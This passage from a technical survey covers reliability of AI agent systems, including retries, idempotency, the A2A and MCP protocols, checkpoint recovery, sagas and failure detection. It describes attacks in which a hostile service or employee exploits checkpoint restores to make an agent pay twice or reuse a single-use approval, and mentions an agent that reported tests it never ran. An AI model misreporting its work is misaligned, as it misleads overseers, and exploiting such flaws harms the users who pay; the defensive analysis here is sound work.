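5. It saves the refund and the finished status of the key in one database transaction, so that a crash cannot leave one without the other.
6. The planner receives the result and removes the request from its queue.
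7. After a set number of failed attempts, the software moves the request to a separate list, the dead-letter queue, for a person or another program to examine. Otherwise one request that always crashes its receiver could block everything behind it.

Slides by Munjal for the MCP Dev Summit use nearly the same rules to stop a refund tool from paying twice after a lost response. In the slides' code sample, the tool checks for the key, pays, and only then stores the key. This prevents a second payment if the retry arrives after the first request has finished. But an agent may work for minutes, and a retry that arrives in the meantime would also pass the check. The "in progress" mark prevents this, as long as the database lets only one request create it.

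The receiver also has to keep its record of keys for as long as a request might be retried. If it deletes keys after one day and somebody resends a refund request from the dead-letter queue after two, the customer gets a second refund.

A transaction covers only the agent's own database. If an outside bank makes the payment, the agent may crash after the bank has paid but before saving the result. The agent then has to repeat the request with a key that the bank recognises, or ask the bank whether the payment exists.

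Language models make it harder to keep the same key across retries. A model that gets no answer may call the refund tool again, perhaps with a differently worded reason. If the software creates a new key for every tool call, or computes the key from the text, the second call looks like a new refund. The same happens if an agent restarts and issues a new key. Each intended action, such as the refund for a particular complaint, should therefore have one key, and ordinary code should store it outside the model's context.

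### Retries at several layers

Retries multiply when several layers of software each retry failed calls. Suppose the payments agent tries a failing tool three times. For each try, a software library sends the tool's server three requests, and for each request, the server tries three times to reach a database. If the database is down, one refund can cause 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 database calls.

This is hard to notice in ordinary testing, because if each database call fails independently 10% of the time, a refund takes only about 1.11 calls on average. The extra load appears when the database is already having problems, and it can delay recovery. A common remedy is to retry at only one layer and have the others pass the error upwards. The model is also a layer, because it may repeat a call after reading an error message, so the surrounding software needs to limit its attempts too.

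### Sending a message with a change, and keeping messages in order

After paying a refund, the payments agent has to notify an accounting agent. If it records the refund but crashes before sending the message, the accounting agent never receives the message. If it sends the message but crashes before recording the refund, the accounting agent books a refund that is missing from the payments database.

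The outbox pattern avoids both outcomes. The agent's software writes the refund and the outgoing message to the same database in one transaction, so it saves either both or neither. A separate program, the relay, reads the saved messages, sends them and marks them as sent. If the relay crashes after sending a message but before marking it, it sends the message again after restarting. An outbox therefore guarantees delivery at least once, so the accounting agent still has to recognise duplicates.

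Retries can also change the order of messages. If the planner sends "raise the discount to 10%" and then "raise it to 15%", and the network loses the first message, the retry arrives last and leaves the discount at 10%. To prevent this, the sender gives each message a sequence number, and the receiver handles messages in that order, holding back number 3 until number 2 has arrived and discarding any number it has already handled. One missing message then blocks all later ones, so if number 2 ends up in the dead-letter queue, somebody has to decide whether number 3 may proceed without it.

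Numbering messages works only between one sender and one receiver. If the planner tells one worker to rename a function and another to use the new name, the second worker may still act first. The planner has to wait for the first worker to report completion, or state the dependency in the second request.

### What A2A and MCP guarantee

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets one agent delegate work to another. The text of version 1.0 became final in March 2026, according to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026). The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools. Its delivery rules changed in July, when it dropped sessions and the ability to resume a broken stream of replies (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An optional addition to MCP, specified in *Tasks Extension* (Chang and McCaffrey, 2026), lets long tool calls run as tasks.

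| Situation | A2A task | Ordinary MCP call | MCP task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who creates the identifier (ID)? | The receiving agent | The client, with a new one for each attempt | The server |
| The connection breaks | The client reconnects and first receives the task's current state | The client must send the request again | The client asks for the state, using the ID it stored |
| The reply containing the task's ID never arrives | The client can list its tasks | Not applicable | The client has no way to find the task |
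| The same request arrives twice | The receiver may detect it by the message's ID | No standard protection | No standard protection |
| A notification never arrives | The client can ask for the current state | The server does not resend it | The client can ask for the current state |

Both protocols are weakest at the first message. Suppose the planner requests the refund through A2A. By default, the call stays open until the task ends or needs input, and Ghumare suspects this setting when calls time out at a gateway, a server that forwards traffic. If the call times out, the planner has no task ID, because A2A lets only the receiving agent create the ID for a new task. The planner can list its tasks but may not be able to tell which one is the refund, because the agent is not required to keep the original message.

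The planner can also resend the request with the same message ID. This is safe only if the receiver checks for duplicates, which the specification makes optional: agents "may utilize the messageId to detect duplicate messages". Clix, a vendor that supports A2A, documents such a check, which uses a separate idempotency key if the client sends one and the message ID otherwise. If A2A let the sender choose the task ID, a repeated request would refer to the same task.

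According to Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026), a server must treat a broken connection during an ordinary MCP call as a cancellation and should stop work as soon as practical. If the call was to issue a refund, the refund may already have gone out. The client's next attempt carries a new ID, so the server cannot use the ID to match it to the first request.

MCP tools can carry a hint that they are idempotent, but clients have no standard way to give them an idempotency key, as MarlzRana's *wip* (2026) pointed out in March. MarlzRana's proposal to add a standard method closed without becoming part of the protocol, and the July list of changes contains nothing similar. In May, the US National Security Agency's *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) warned that developers may overlook idempotency entirely because MCP does not enforce it. A tool can still require a key as an ordinary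 input, as Munjal's refund tool does.

Protection is much better once an MCP task exists and the client has its ID. The server must not return the ID until it has durably created the task, and Chang and McCaffrey advise clients to save the ID on disk so they can ask about the task again after a crash. If the server needs information during the task, it gives each question a key that it never reuses, and it should ignore a second answer to the same question. However, the server may delete the task after its stated lifetime, so a client that returns too late may not find it.

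Neither A2A nor MCP makes notifications reliable. A2A agents must only "attempt delivery at least once", so a single failed attempt satisfies the rule. Retries are optional, and clients should expect duplicates. MCP servers need not send task notifications, but any they do send contain the task's full current state, so a client that misses one can catch up from the next. In both protocols, a client should poll for the task's state periodically and use notifications to learn of changes sooner.

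These provisions also depend on how each server stores its tasks. Ghumare notes that A2A's software development kits keep tasks in memory by default, so a restart erases tasks that clients may ask about hours later.

### The end-to-end argument

A protocol can establish that a request arrived and took effect once, but not that it was the right request. In *End-to-End Arguments in System Design*, Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued that some functions can be complete and correct only with the help of the programs at the two ends of a connection. Checks inside the network make errors rarer, but the programs still need their own checks.

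Their example from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) shows why. A network there verified a checksum on every hop between gateways, and programmers assumed this made transmission reliable. But one gateway occasionally swapped two bytes while copying data in its memory, where no checksum protected them. The swaps corrupted parts of an operating system's source code, and the owners had to compare the files with old printouts by hand. Saltzer and colleagues recommend that the receiver read the finished file back from its disk and compute a checksum for the sender to compare with the original's.

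They still see a use for reliability inside the network. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a transfer of a hundred messages arrives complete only about 37% of the time. Resending only the lost messages takes much less work than starting over, especially when starting over means repeating several minutes of an agent's work. Queues and retries between agents are useful for the same reason, as long as nobody mistakes them for a check of the result.

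Saltzer and colleagues also distinguish an acknowledgement that a message arrived from an acknowledgement that the receiver acted on it. The sender really wants the second, "I did it", which only the receiving program can send. With language models, even this is not enough, because an agent can write "I did it" without having done anything, like the worker in the shop example that reported tests it never ran. Moors, in *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"*, treats trust as an important criterion for deciding where to put a function. Here, that criterion favours a check that does not rely on the agent's word, such as having the planner's software look up the refund in the bank's records or run the tests itself.

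The check has to compare the result with the original purpose as well as with the message. If the planner's request names the wrong order, the payments agent can refund that order exactly once, and every acknowledgement will still be correct.

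## How can interrupted work be resumed or undone?

An agent that crashes halfway through a job needs a way to recover, even if each request is delivered exactly once. Suppose the payments agent handles a complaint in four steps: it reads the customer's message, has the model decide on a refund of 25 euros, pays the refund, and emails the customer. If its machine crashes after the payment, starting over risks a second refund, while giving up leaves the customer without an explanation. The system can either resume the job after the last completed step or undo the steps already taken.

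### Replaying a log

A checkpoint is a saved state from which interrupted work can resume. Durable execution goes further and records every completed step, so that a restarted program reuses the recorded results. It divides the program into workflow code, which decides what happens next, and activities, which do everything that reaches outside the program, such as calling the model or paying a refund. Temporal's *Event History walkthrough with the Go SDK*, from a company that makes a durable execution engine, goes through a crash in detail. For the refund, the steps would be:

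1. The workflow code requests a model call. The engine makes the call and writes the answer, "refund 25 euros", to a log on disk.
2. The workflow code requests the payment. The engine makes it and logs the bank's confirmation.
3. The machine crashes before the email goes out.
4. After a timeout, which is 10 seconds by default at Temporal, the engine gives the job to another machine.
5. The workflow code runs again from its first line. When it requests the model call, the engine returns the logged answer without calling the model. It does the same for the payment.
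6. The log contains no result for the email, so the engine sends it and the job continues normally.

Replay works only if the workflow code is deterministic, meaning that the same inputs and results always lead to the same next step. *Events*, a documentation page from the AI company Mistral, gives this as the reason a replay produces the same sequence of operations. If the code used the current time to choose its next step, a replay might request an email where the log contains a payment. Language models are not deterministic, but replay still works because the engine never calls the model again for a completed step.

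If a crash happens after the bank pays but before the payment is logged, the engine still repeats the request. The bank can recognise the repeat as long as the amount and the idempotency key both come from the log.

### Saving the state between steps

LangGraph is an open-source framework that arranges an agent's work as a graph of steps called nodes. According to *Durable execution*, published by LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a resumed job normally starts at the beginning of the node where it stopped. If one node both asks the model for an amount and pays it, a crash after the payment means the model is asked again when the job resumes, and the new amount may differ from the one already paid.

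LangChain therefore advises developers to put each random operation and each external action into its own "task", whose saved result LangGraph can reuse. Tasks should also be idempotent, because one that started but did not finish will run again. Developers can choose when LangGraph saves:

- In "sync" mode, it writes each checkpoint before the next step starts.
- In "async" mode, it writes while the next step runs, so a crash may lose a checkpoint.
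- In "exit" mode, it writes only when the run ends or pauses, so a crash in the middle loses all progress since the run began or last resumed.

LlamaIndex's framework lets developers choose when to take snapshots or use a runtime that logs every step in a database. Temporal's *LangGraph integration* combines the two approaches by running each LangGraph node either as a logged activity or as deterministic workflow code. However, a node that makes several calls is still a single activity, so a crash inside it can repeat all of them.

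### What a restored checkpoint cannot take back

Restoring a checkpoint resets an agent's memory but not external records, such as a bank's. This is known as the output commit problem. Before a system sends anything to the outside world, it must ensure that no later crash can return it to a state with no record of having sent it. Google warns in its Agent Development Kit (ADK) documentation that rewinding a session does not restore external systems, and leaves that task to the developer.

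Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, show how this can make a bank pay twice:

1. A user asks an agent to send 500 dollars to Bob. The framework saves a checkpoint.
2. The model makes up a unique reference number, and the bank transfers the money.
3. The agent asks a receipt service to confirm the payment. Bob controls the service, and its malformed reply crashes the agent.
4. The framework restores the checkpoint from before the transfer, so the agent's context no longer mentions it.
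5. The model writes the transfer request again, with a new reference number.
6. The bank looks for duplicates by reference number, finds none and pays again.

Bob now has 1,000 dollars, and he can repeat the trick. Each transfer looks legitimate in the bank's records because it has its own number.

Zheng and colleagues tested this on a simulated bank, using Claude Code with the open model Qwen3-32B. A duplicate payment occurred in all 10 trials that restored a checkpoint and in none of the 10 that did not. With so few trials, the true rate of duplicates after a restore could be as low as about 69% at the 95% confidence level. But a high rate is expected, because two random reference numbers almost never match. Setting the model's randomness to zero does not reliably prevent duplicates, because rounding differences in graphics processors can still change its output.

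Keeping the reference number outside the checkpoint, like any idempotency key, would prevent this duplicate. It would still leave open what to do if the restored model's request has a different amount or recipient.

A restored checkpoint can also bring back a permission that the agent has already used. In another scenario from *ACRFence*, a manager approves deleting one customer's data, and the agent receives a single-use token and deletes the data. A malicious employee then rewinds the agent to the moment after the approval and directs it to delete a different customer's data. Both attempts succeeded when the server checked only the token's signature. When the server also kept a list of used tokens, it rejected every reuse.

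Zheng and colleagues also surveyed 12 agent frameworks and coding tools, including LangGraph, CrewAI, Google's ADK, Claude Code and Cursor. They found at least 45 reported problems with the side effects of tool calls, including at least one in each product. No framework enforced exactly-once effects for tools. The reports include duplicate emails from CrewAI and duplicate charges in n8n, a tool for automating office tasks. But some of the problems don't involve checkpoints. For example, LiveKit, a framework for voice agents, calls tools twice when it starts preparing an answer early. The survey shows that repeated effects are widespread, but not how many come from restoring a checkpoint.

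*ACRFence* proposes a rule called replay-or-fork. A program between the agent and its tools logs every irreversible call. After a restore, a small language model compares each new call with the log. If only details such as the reference number or the time differ, the program returns the recorded response without calling the tool (replay). If the intent differs, for example because a payment would go to somebody else, the program blocks the call until the agent explicitly starts a new branch of the job (fork).

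The paper does not implement or evaluate this fix. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the comparing model could misjudge a call or be deliberately deceived. Legitimate repetition could also be a problem, because a second transfer of 500 dollars to Bob looks the same whether the user intended it or not.

### What frameworks do when they resume

In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan (2026) turned the expectations for resuming a job into six testable properties and measured five frameworks against them. The tests used ordinary code instead of language models, which made the results repeatable. They counted external effects in a separate record.

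| Property | What it demands | Violation that Khan measured |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix continuation | Work continues from the last recorded state | CrewAI rebuilt its state from the initial values |
| Effect exactly-once | No effect repeats unless the user asks for a new branch | LangGraph and CrewAI repeated completed work after a crash |
| Fork determinism | A new answer to an earlier question leads to a new outcome | LangGraph reused the old answer |
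| Checkpoint validity | The framework refuses to save malformed data | LangGraph saved it without an error |
| Consume-once | One approval triggers one action | LangGraph acted several times when several processes delivered the approval |
| Recovery determinism | The same saved state always leads to the same recovery | None, but Khan tested only LangGraph |

LlamaIndex did best, as one of its two methods for pausing until a person answers met all five properties that Khan tested. The other method repeats the work done before the pause, as documented. AutoGen AgentChat, a Microsoft framework, passed the three tests that applied to it. A fifth framework, pydantic-graph, never repeated an effect, but only because it would not resume after a crash inside a step. In the first section's terms, this preserved its safety properties but sacrificed liveness.

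LangGraph reused completed work after a pause for human input, but after a crash it ran a completed task again even though the result was already on disk, which contradicts its documentation. CrewAI also ran a completed step twice, but the error was harder to see because CrewAI reset its own counter before the second run, so the counter showed the right total. If that step charged a credit card, the customer would pay twice and the job's state would still look correct.

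LangGraph carried out an approved action more than once when several processes delivered the same approval at about the same time, which can happen if a user clicks twice or a server retries. With 16 processes, it carried out the action 16 times in each of ten repetitions, on both databases tested. Duplicates can be triggered for as long as the action is running. When the action took two seconds, four processes whose deliveries were up to a second apart all triggered it. An agent that calls a model before acting would leave a similar period open to duplicates. Khan's fix requires a process to claim the approval in the shared database before starting the action. With the fix, one process succeeded in every repetition and the others received an error.

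Khan also proved that some of these properties conflict if messages carry too little information. For example, a "yes" may arrive for an approval that the agent has already acted on. It could be an accidental duplicate, which the agent should ignore, or a deliberate request to run the action again on a new branch. If nothing in the message distinguishes the two, no program can always handle both correctly.

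These verdicts apply to particular versions from July 2026, and Khan does not estimate how often the violations occur in practice. Still, the verdicts show that developers who move a payment workflow between frameworks cannot assume that "resume" means the same thing in both.

### Checking a change of course in advance

Some agents can also fork a job into alternative branches, restore an earlier checkpoint and merge the branches later. *When Can Agents Safely Checkpoint, Fork, Restore, and Merge?* (Zheng, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that buys one laptop for a school. The agent saves a checkpoint, obtains approval for one purchase, chooses supplier R and authorises the payment. Then it restores the checkpoint to look at supplier L and merges that branch into the current job. The restored files have no record of the approval or the payment, so the agent may ask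 for approval again, or order from L after committing the school's money to R.

The checker relies on a record that the agent cannot alter. The record lists the ways the task may finish, the actions the system has already authorised, the rules that apply, and which calls refer to the same action. Matching calls matters because a restored call to "approve purchase 42" should reuse the existing approval instead of requesting another. The checker lists every permitted way to finish and removes those that could leave a required outcome impossible. It then returns all the safe ways to continue, or a proof that there are none.

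Two plans can each be safe on their own but impossible to combine. Suppose a normal software release requires approval before deployment, while an emergency release deploys first and files a report afterwards. A job that must keep both options open has no safe first step towards deployment, because deploying immediately rules out the normal procedure and blocking deployment until someone approves it rules out the emergency one. The checker therefore rejects the combination.

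Zheng, Song and colleagues verified the central parts of the method in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and ran tests with up to 128 possible outcomes. The guarantee requires a finite list of relevant calls and outcomes, and a written policy. A purchasing process may have these, but an agent searching for an unknown bug usually doesn't.

### When the model rewrites its own program

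Replay assumes that the restarted program is the same one that crashed, but in some systems the model writes the workflow code and, after a failure, reads the error message and rewrites it. *Call-Level Revision Contracts for LLM-Authored Workflows* (Jiang, Pan and Wu, 2026) studies this on a platform that produces images and videos through paid services. If a script has paid for three images when the fourth call fails, a rewritten script that starts from scratch pays for those three again.

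A durable execution engine can avoid the extra cost but may introduce another error. It matches each call to the log by its position in the sequence without comparing the inputs, so if the model rewrites the description of the first image, the engine returns the old image and the run ends successfully with the wrong one.

Jiang and colleagues instead identify each call by its place in the code, the parallel branch it runs in and how many times the code at that place has already run. After a call succeeds, the model may change the surrounding code but not the line that makes the call. Before the new script starts, the system rejects any version that removes or alters such a line. While the script runs, the system also compares a short fingerprint of each call's inputs with the recorded one, and stops if they differ.

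In 22 repairs that passed the first check, the system reused 258 completed calls and repeated none. In a live test with six parallel calls, it made seven paid calls; running all six twice would have taken twelve. The method saved nothing over the alternatives when the failure came at the end of a sequence with no parallel branches.

The method also rejects some harmless changes. In one repair, the model moved an image call into a helper function without changing what it did. An ordinary engine would have reused the recorded images. The new method detected a call in a new place and stopped the script before it spent anything. Jiang and colleagues prove that no identifier based only on such local information can both keep matching a call after every move and always avoid reusing the wrong result. They chose to accept some unnecessary rewrites rather than risk delivering a wrong image.

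### Committing everything at once

Sometimes the agent cannot finish the job at all, and the system has to deal with the steps already taken. One approach is to make nothing final until every part can succeed. Two-phase commit does this for databases, with one program acting as coordinator:

1. The coordinator asks every database to prepare. Each one makes the change provisionally, locks the affected records, saves enough information to go either way, and votes yes or no.
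2. If all vote yes, the coordinator decides to commit. Otherwise it decides to abort. It logs the decision and sends it to every database, which then carries it out and releases its locks.

The weak point is the time between the vote and the decision. Suppose the shop's payments database has voted yes, and then the coordinator crashes. The payments database cannot commit, because the stock database may have voted no. It cannot abort either, because the coordinator may have sent the stock database a commit decision just before crashing. Querying the stock database helps only if that database has received the decision, has voted no or has not yet voted. If it has also voted yes but received no decision, both databases must keep their records locked until the coordinator recovers.

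*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) rejects two-phase commit for agents because of this blocking and the extra coordination. Even without a crash, slow agents hold locks for longer. If an agent makes ten model calls of 30 seconds each between its first change and the final decision, other agents may have to wait five minutes for the same records. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) points to a more basic obstacle: mail servers and ordinary web services have no "prepare" request, so an agent cannot include them in the protocol.

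### Sagas: undoing one step at a time

*Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) addresses long database transactions that make shorter ones wait. A saga splits the long transaction into a series of short ones, each of which becomes final and releases its locks as soon as it finishes. The developer pairs each step with a compensation, a later action that reverses its effect. The database guarantees that either every step succeeds or compensations make up for the completed steps.

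*SagaLLM* applies this to a trip with five bookings: a flight to Berlin, a hotel there, a train to Cologne, a hotel there and a flight home. If the Cologne hotel has no rooms, the system cancels the train, then the Berlin hotel, then the flight to Berlin. It works backwards because later bookings may depend on earlier ones.

A compensation does not undo every effect of the original action. The airline may charge a cancellation fee, and another traveller may have gone elsewhere because the agent was holding the last room. Sagas therefore give up isolation, the property that others cannot see or act on a half-finished job.

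Compensations can fail as well. If each of the five bookings independently succeeds 95% of the time, about 23% of trips fail at some point. If each cancellation also fails 5% of the time and nobody retries it, about 2% of all trips end up only partly cancelled. Compensations therefore need the same retries and duplicate protection as the original steps.

To undo a step, an agent also needs details such as the booking reference and cancellation deadline, which the model may overlook in a long context. *SagaLLM*, by Chang and Geng, stores these details outside the context, along with a record of which bookings depend on others. It also uses separate checking agents, each with its own short context.

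Their experiments, from March 2025, show why they distrusted a single long context. In one, a model planned a family's Thanksgiving dinner for six o'clock and was then told that the father's plane would land three hours late. Claude 3.7 produced a new plan that moved dinner to 6:30, left the oven unattended, allowed half an hour for a one-hour drive and shortened the preparation of the side dishes. All of these broke rules still in its context. OpenAI's o1 followed the rules but added half an hour for traffic that nobody had mentioned.

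In *SagaLLM*, checking agents store each person's position and the remaining constraints, and the planner restarts from the last saved state. The example is a good argument for storing constraints outside the conversation, but it is weak evidence about undoing real actions because the four test problems were planning exercises and the models are far behind those of late 2026.

### Holding back what cannot be undone

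Some actions, such as sending an email, cannot be undone by a compensating action. The usual rule is therefore to put them after every step that might fail, or to make them wait for a person's approval. For example, if an agent books a flight, a hotel and a car before it emails the confirmation, and one booking fails, it only has to cancel the bookings it has already made.

An agent chooses its steps as it goes and may send the email too early. *Atomix* enforces the order in software. A small adapter around each tool assigns its actions to one of three main classes:

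| Kind of action | Example | When the agent calls the tool | If the job fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Hotel reservation | Happens immediately | *Atomix* runs the compensation |
| Bufferable | Writing a local file | *Atomix* holds it back | *Atomix* discards it |
| Irreversible | Confirmation email | *Atomix* holds it back and tells the agent that it is in a queue | *Atomix* discards it |

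When the agent has finished, the orchestrator declares that no more actions will follow. *Atomix* releases the email only after this declaration and once no earlier work on the same resources can still arrive. The second condition matters when several agents share those resources.

Mohammadi and colleagues compared *Atomix* with their own versions of other methods. In one test, the agent tried to send an email and the job then failed in one of five ways, so no email should have gone out. With sagas, 400 of 500 emails were sent anyway. With replay from checkpoints, 200 were sent, because retried calls sent the email again. *Atomix* sent none, and it still delivered all 500 emails from jobs that succeeded.

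Two other methods that hold emails back also let none escape, so the benefit comes from waiting, not from anything unique to *Atomix*. Its main advantage over them was convenience, since it took 17 lines of code per tool instead of 30 or 50. The protection also depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabeled the email, 300 of 500 escaped.

Holding actions back did little to improve ordinary recovery. On customer-service tasks in which 30% of tool calls failed, *Atomix*, which holds actions back, completed 17 of 30 tasks cleanly and checkpoint replay completed 16, a difference that could easily be chance. The other methods completed at most two. A 30% failure rate is a stress test, so these results do not predict everyday performance.

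Waiting also limits the agent, because it cannot use the result of an action that has not happened yet, such as a reply to the email. *Atomix* cannot prevent a job with two irreversible actions from being left half done, for example if the bank transfer goes out and the email then fails permanently. Mohammadi and colleagues note that only a commit protocol inside the tools themselves could prevent this. *Atomix* retries a limited number of times, then stops and reports which action went out. It is therefore safest to allow one irreversible action per job, followed only by steps that the system can repeat until they succeed.

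*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to an agent's files. The agent's commands change a separate copy of the working folder, and messages to the outside go into an outbox. At the end, the system checks the whole job against a set of rules, including whether any outgoing message contains secret data. If the job passes, *Cordon* moves the changes to the real folder and releases the messages. Otherwise it discards both.

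Discarding a copy undoes more than restoring files with Git. In 15 trials based on five scripted mistakes, *Cordon* undid the damage in a median of 4.17 milliseconds, and the agent could continue its work every time. The agent could never continue after a plain Git restore, because that left new, untracked files in place. A more thorough Git clean-up succeeded in 12 of the 15 trials and failed when the mistake had changed file permissions.

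*Cordon* also stopped harmful actions, such as a clean-up command that deletes too many files, in all 45 workflows that Chen and colleagues designed to be risky. Versions of existing defences did so in 14. *Cordon* achieved a perfect score partly because the workflows contained the kinds of risk it has rules for. A refund of the wrong amount could pass without breaking any of these rules. When every request was approved, the jobs took an average of 31.35 seconds with *Cordon* and 25.55 seconds without it.

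*Cordon* can crash too, and its recovery depends on how far the job had got. If no command had run, it cancels the job. If it was still checking the rules, it checks them again. If it had started moving changes to the real folder, it compares the files with a saved list and either finishes or rolls back. It does not resolve the other two cases automatically. If a command was running, it cannot determine how much the command had done, so it leaves the job for a person to check. If a message had already left the outbox, it sends the message again only with evidence that the earlier attempt failed.

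## How does a system notice a failed agent and replace it?

A saved log is useful only if another program notices that the agent has stopped and starts a replacement. The job sits idle if the replacement starts too late, but if it starts too early, two agents do the same work and may disagree, like the two checkers in the shop example that returned different verdicts.

### Heartbeats and timeouts

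The usual sign of life is a heartbeat, a short message that an agent's software sends at regular intervals. A failure detector is a program that listens for heartbeats and lists the agents it suspects of having crashed. Chandra and Toueg (1996), in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, outlined a simple one:

1. Every process regularly sends a message to all the others to show that it is alive.
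2. If a process hears nothing from another before a timeout, it adds the silent process to its list of suspects.
3. If a message from the suspect arrives after all, it removes the suspect from the list and allows it a longer timeout in future.

Chandra and Toueg describe failure detectors by two properties. Completeness means that the detector eventually suspects every process that crashes. Accuracy limits how often it suspects processes that are still working. A detector can easily achieve completeness alone by suspecting every process, or accuracy alone by suspecting none.

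Suppose an agent sends a heartbeat every 10 seconds and the network loses 5% of heartbeats, independently of one another. A longer timeout reduces false alarms but delays the discovery of a real crash:

| Timeout after the last heartbeat | False alarms per agent | Time to notice a real crash |
|---|---|---|
| 15 seconds | about 410 a day | 5–15 seconds |
| 25 seconds | about 21 a day | 15–25 seconds |
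| 35 seconds | about 1 a day | 25–35 seconds |
| 45 seconds | about 1 in 20 days | 35–45 seconds |

In practice, messages are often lost in clusters, so a brief network outage can make every agent seem to have failed at once. Restarting them all would make matters worse.

No program can guarantee a reliable detector in a fully asynchronous network, because such a detector would make it possible to solve the consensus problem that Fischer, Lynch and Paterson proved unsolvable. But Chandra and Toueg showed that a very unreliable detector is enough for consensus if most processes keep working. From some moment on, each crashed process must be permanently suspected by at least one working process, and at least one working process must not be suspected by any other. The detector may keep making mistakes about the others. In practice, these conditions only have to last until the group has decided.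 If they never hold, the group may never decide, but its members still cannot reach contradictory decisions.

### A running process may still be stuck

The harness, the ordinary program that calls the model and runs its tools, has to send the heartbeats because a model cannot send them while it is writing an answer. If the planner could see only finished turns, it would have to wait longer than the longest healthy turn before it could treat an agent as failed, and requests to write code took 6.3 minutes on average in the coding sessions described earlier.

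A harness can keep sending heartbeats after the agent's work has stopped. *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* (Gosmar, Coin and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for how agents should report their condition, advises against sending heartbeats from a separate thread, a part of the program that runs independently, because it can continue while the main loop is blocked. It recommends sending them from the main loop instead. This works only if the loop can send heartbeats while it waits for the model; otherwise every long model call looks like a crash.

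The protocol reports several conditions separately. Lifecycle covers whether the agent is running and busy, health covers whether it can work properly, and each task has its own state. (Two further categories cover whose turn it is to speak in a group conversation and whether an operator has restricted the agent.) The distinctions matter because a restart helps in only some cases:

| Situation | Lifecycle | Health | Task | Sensible response |
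|---|---|---|---|---|
| A long model call | Busy | Healthy | Working | Wait |
| A person has to approve a refund | Idle | Healthy | Awaiting approval | Remind the person |
| The model provider limits requests | Busy | Rate-limited | Retrying | Slow down, since a replacement would meet the same limit |
| A tool call never returns | Busy | Stalled | Working | Cancel the call or restart the agent |
| The machine loses power | Unreachable | Unknown | Last known state, marked as stale | Hand over the task |

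A server marks an agent as unreachable when it has received no heartbeat for 2.5 heartbeat intervals, which allows for one lost heartbeat. The server also keeps a counter that rises whenever the agent completes a step, such as a model call or a tool call. If the agent has a task in progress and the counter hasn't risen within a set time limit, the server marks the agent as stalled. The limit has to suit the work, since a 60-second limit would flag a healthy web search that takes 80 seconds.

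An agent that repeats the same useless tool call completes a step each time, so its counter keeps rising. The protocol's optional time limit for a whole task would eventually catch it. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) tests fault detection on such loops, on delegated tasks that time out, and on replies that arrive about 15 seconds late. The agent's process stays alive in all three cases, so heartbeats alone don't detect these faults.

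Other programs can also report what they observe about an agent. A supervisor on the same machine may detect that the agent's process has exited and report a crash, which is more reliable than inferring one from silence. A second agent can report that its calls to the first keep timing out, and the server shows this next to the first agent's own report that it is healthy. The protocol is a first draft from October 2026, and Gosmar and colleagues give no measurements of how well it works.

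Monitoring an agent from outside may not reveal why it failed. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes an early version of the company's hosted agent service that kept the harness, the session's log and the agent's working files in one container, an isolated environment on a server. Engineers monitored it through a stream of events, which looked the same whether the harness had a bug, a packet was lost or the container had died.

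### When the replaced agent comes back

A system that replaces a silent agent has to assume the agent may still be running. Leases and fencing tokens make the replacement safe. A lease is a temporary right to act on something, such as a file. It expires at a set time unless the holder renews it, so a crashed agent can't block the file forever. A fencing token is a number that comes with the lease and increases each time the lease goes to a new holder.

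Suppose agent A is editing the shop's price file when its machine freezes for a minute and a half:

| Time | What happens | Highest token the file store has seen |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | A receives a 60-second lease with token 33 and registers the token with the store | 33 |
| 10 s | A has read the file and prepared a new version, but its machine freezes before it can write | 33 |
| 60 s | A's lease lapses | 33 |
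| 65 s | B receives a lease with token 34, registers the token and reads the file | 34 |
| 90 s | B writes its version with token 34, and the store accepts it | 34 |
| 100 s | A's machine wakes up and sends A's version with token 33, and the store refuses it | 34 |

Without the token, A would overwrite B's work. A could check its lease before writing, but its machine might freeze between the check and the write. *How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) describes this problem in ordinary programs, which may pause to clear unused memory, and notes that the error can occur even if the service that hands out the leases works perfectly. According to the documentation of etcd, an open-source store used to coordinate servers, leases also depend on clocks and can expire when they should not.

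B has to register its token before it reads the file. Otherwise A could resume at 80 seconds and write successfully, because the store would not yet have received a token higher than 33. B would then overwrite A's change with a version based on the old file. In the example from Hazelcast, a company that makes a distributed data store, each client likewise passes its token to the shared resource after acquiring the lock.

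The store has to compare the tokens, which many services cannot do. A mail server, for example, will send A's email whatever token A holds. A small program can check the token before passing an agent's requests to such a service, provided the agent has no other way to reach it. Chandra and Toueg mention that Isis, an older system, instead forced any wrongly suspected process to crash. This prevents two agents from being active at once, but only if the system can stop the suspected one.

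### HearthNet: a test with real devices

*HearthNet* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds most of this into a smart home. A root agent named Rupert takes requests and divides the work. Jeeves manages lights and speakers, and Darcy, which runs on an Android phone, operates apps that have no other interface. A fourth agent, Dewey, records events in a Git repository but gives no orders. Each record creates a commit, a numbered version of the shared state.

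Rupert must issue a short-lived lease before Jeeves or Darcy can change anything. The lease names the agent, the device, the permitted action, the expiry time and the commit Rupert based its decision on. The software that controls the device refuses a command if the lease is missing, has expired, doesn't cover the command or refers to an outdated commit.

If Jeeves fails halfway through an evening routine, recovery works as follows:

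1. Rupert marks Jeeves as unresponsive after two missed heartbeat intervals. The message broker, which passes messages between the agents, also announces unexpected disconnections.
2. Rupert reads Dewey's records and sorts the tasks it had handed out into confirmed, in-flight and blocked.
3. It closes the confirmed tasks.
4. It gives an in-flight task to another agent only if that agent has the required abilities and Rupert can issue it a new lease under the current state.
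5. If no agent qualifies, the task goes into a queue for later attempts or to a person.
6. When Jeeves restarts, it loads the current state from the repository. If it sends a command based on an old commit or an old lease, Rupert rejects the command, and Jeeves has to ask for a new lease.

An in-flight task may already have taken effect, so a task that must not happen twice, such as ordering coffee, still needs an idempotency key.

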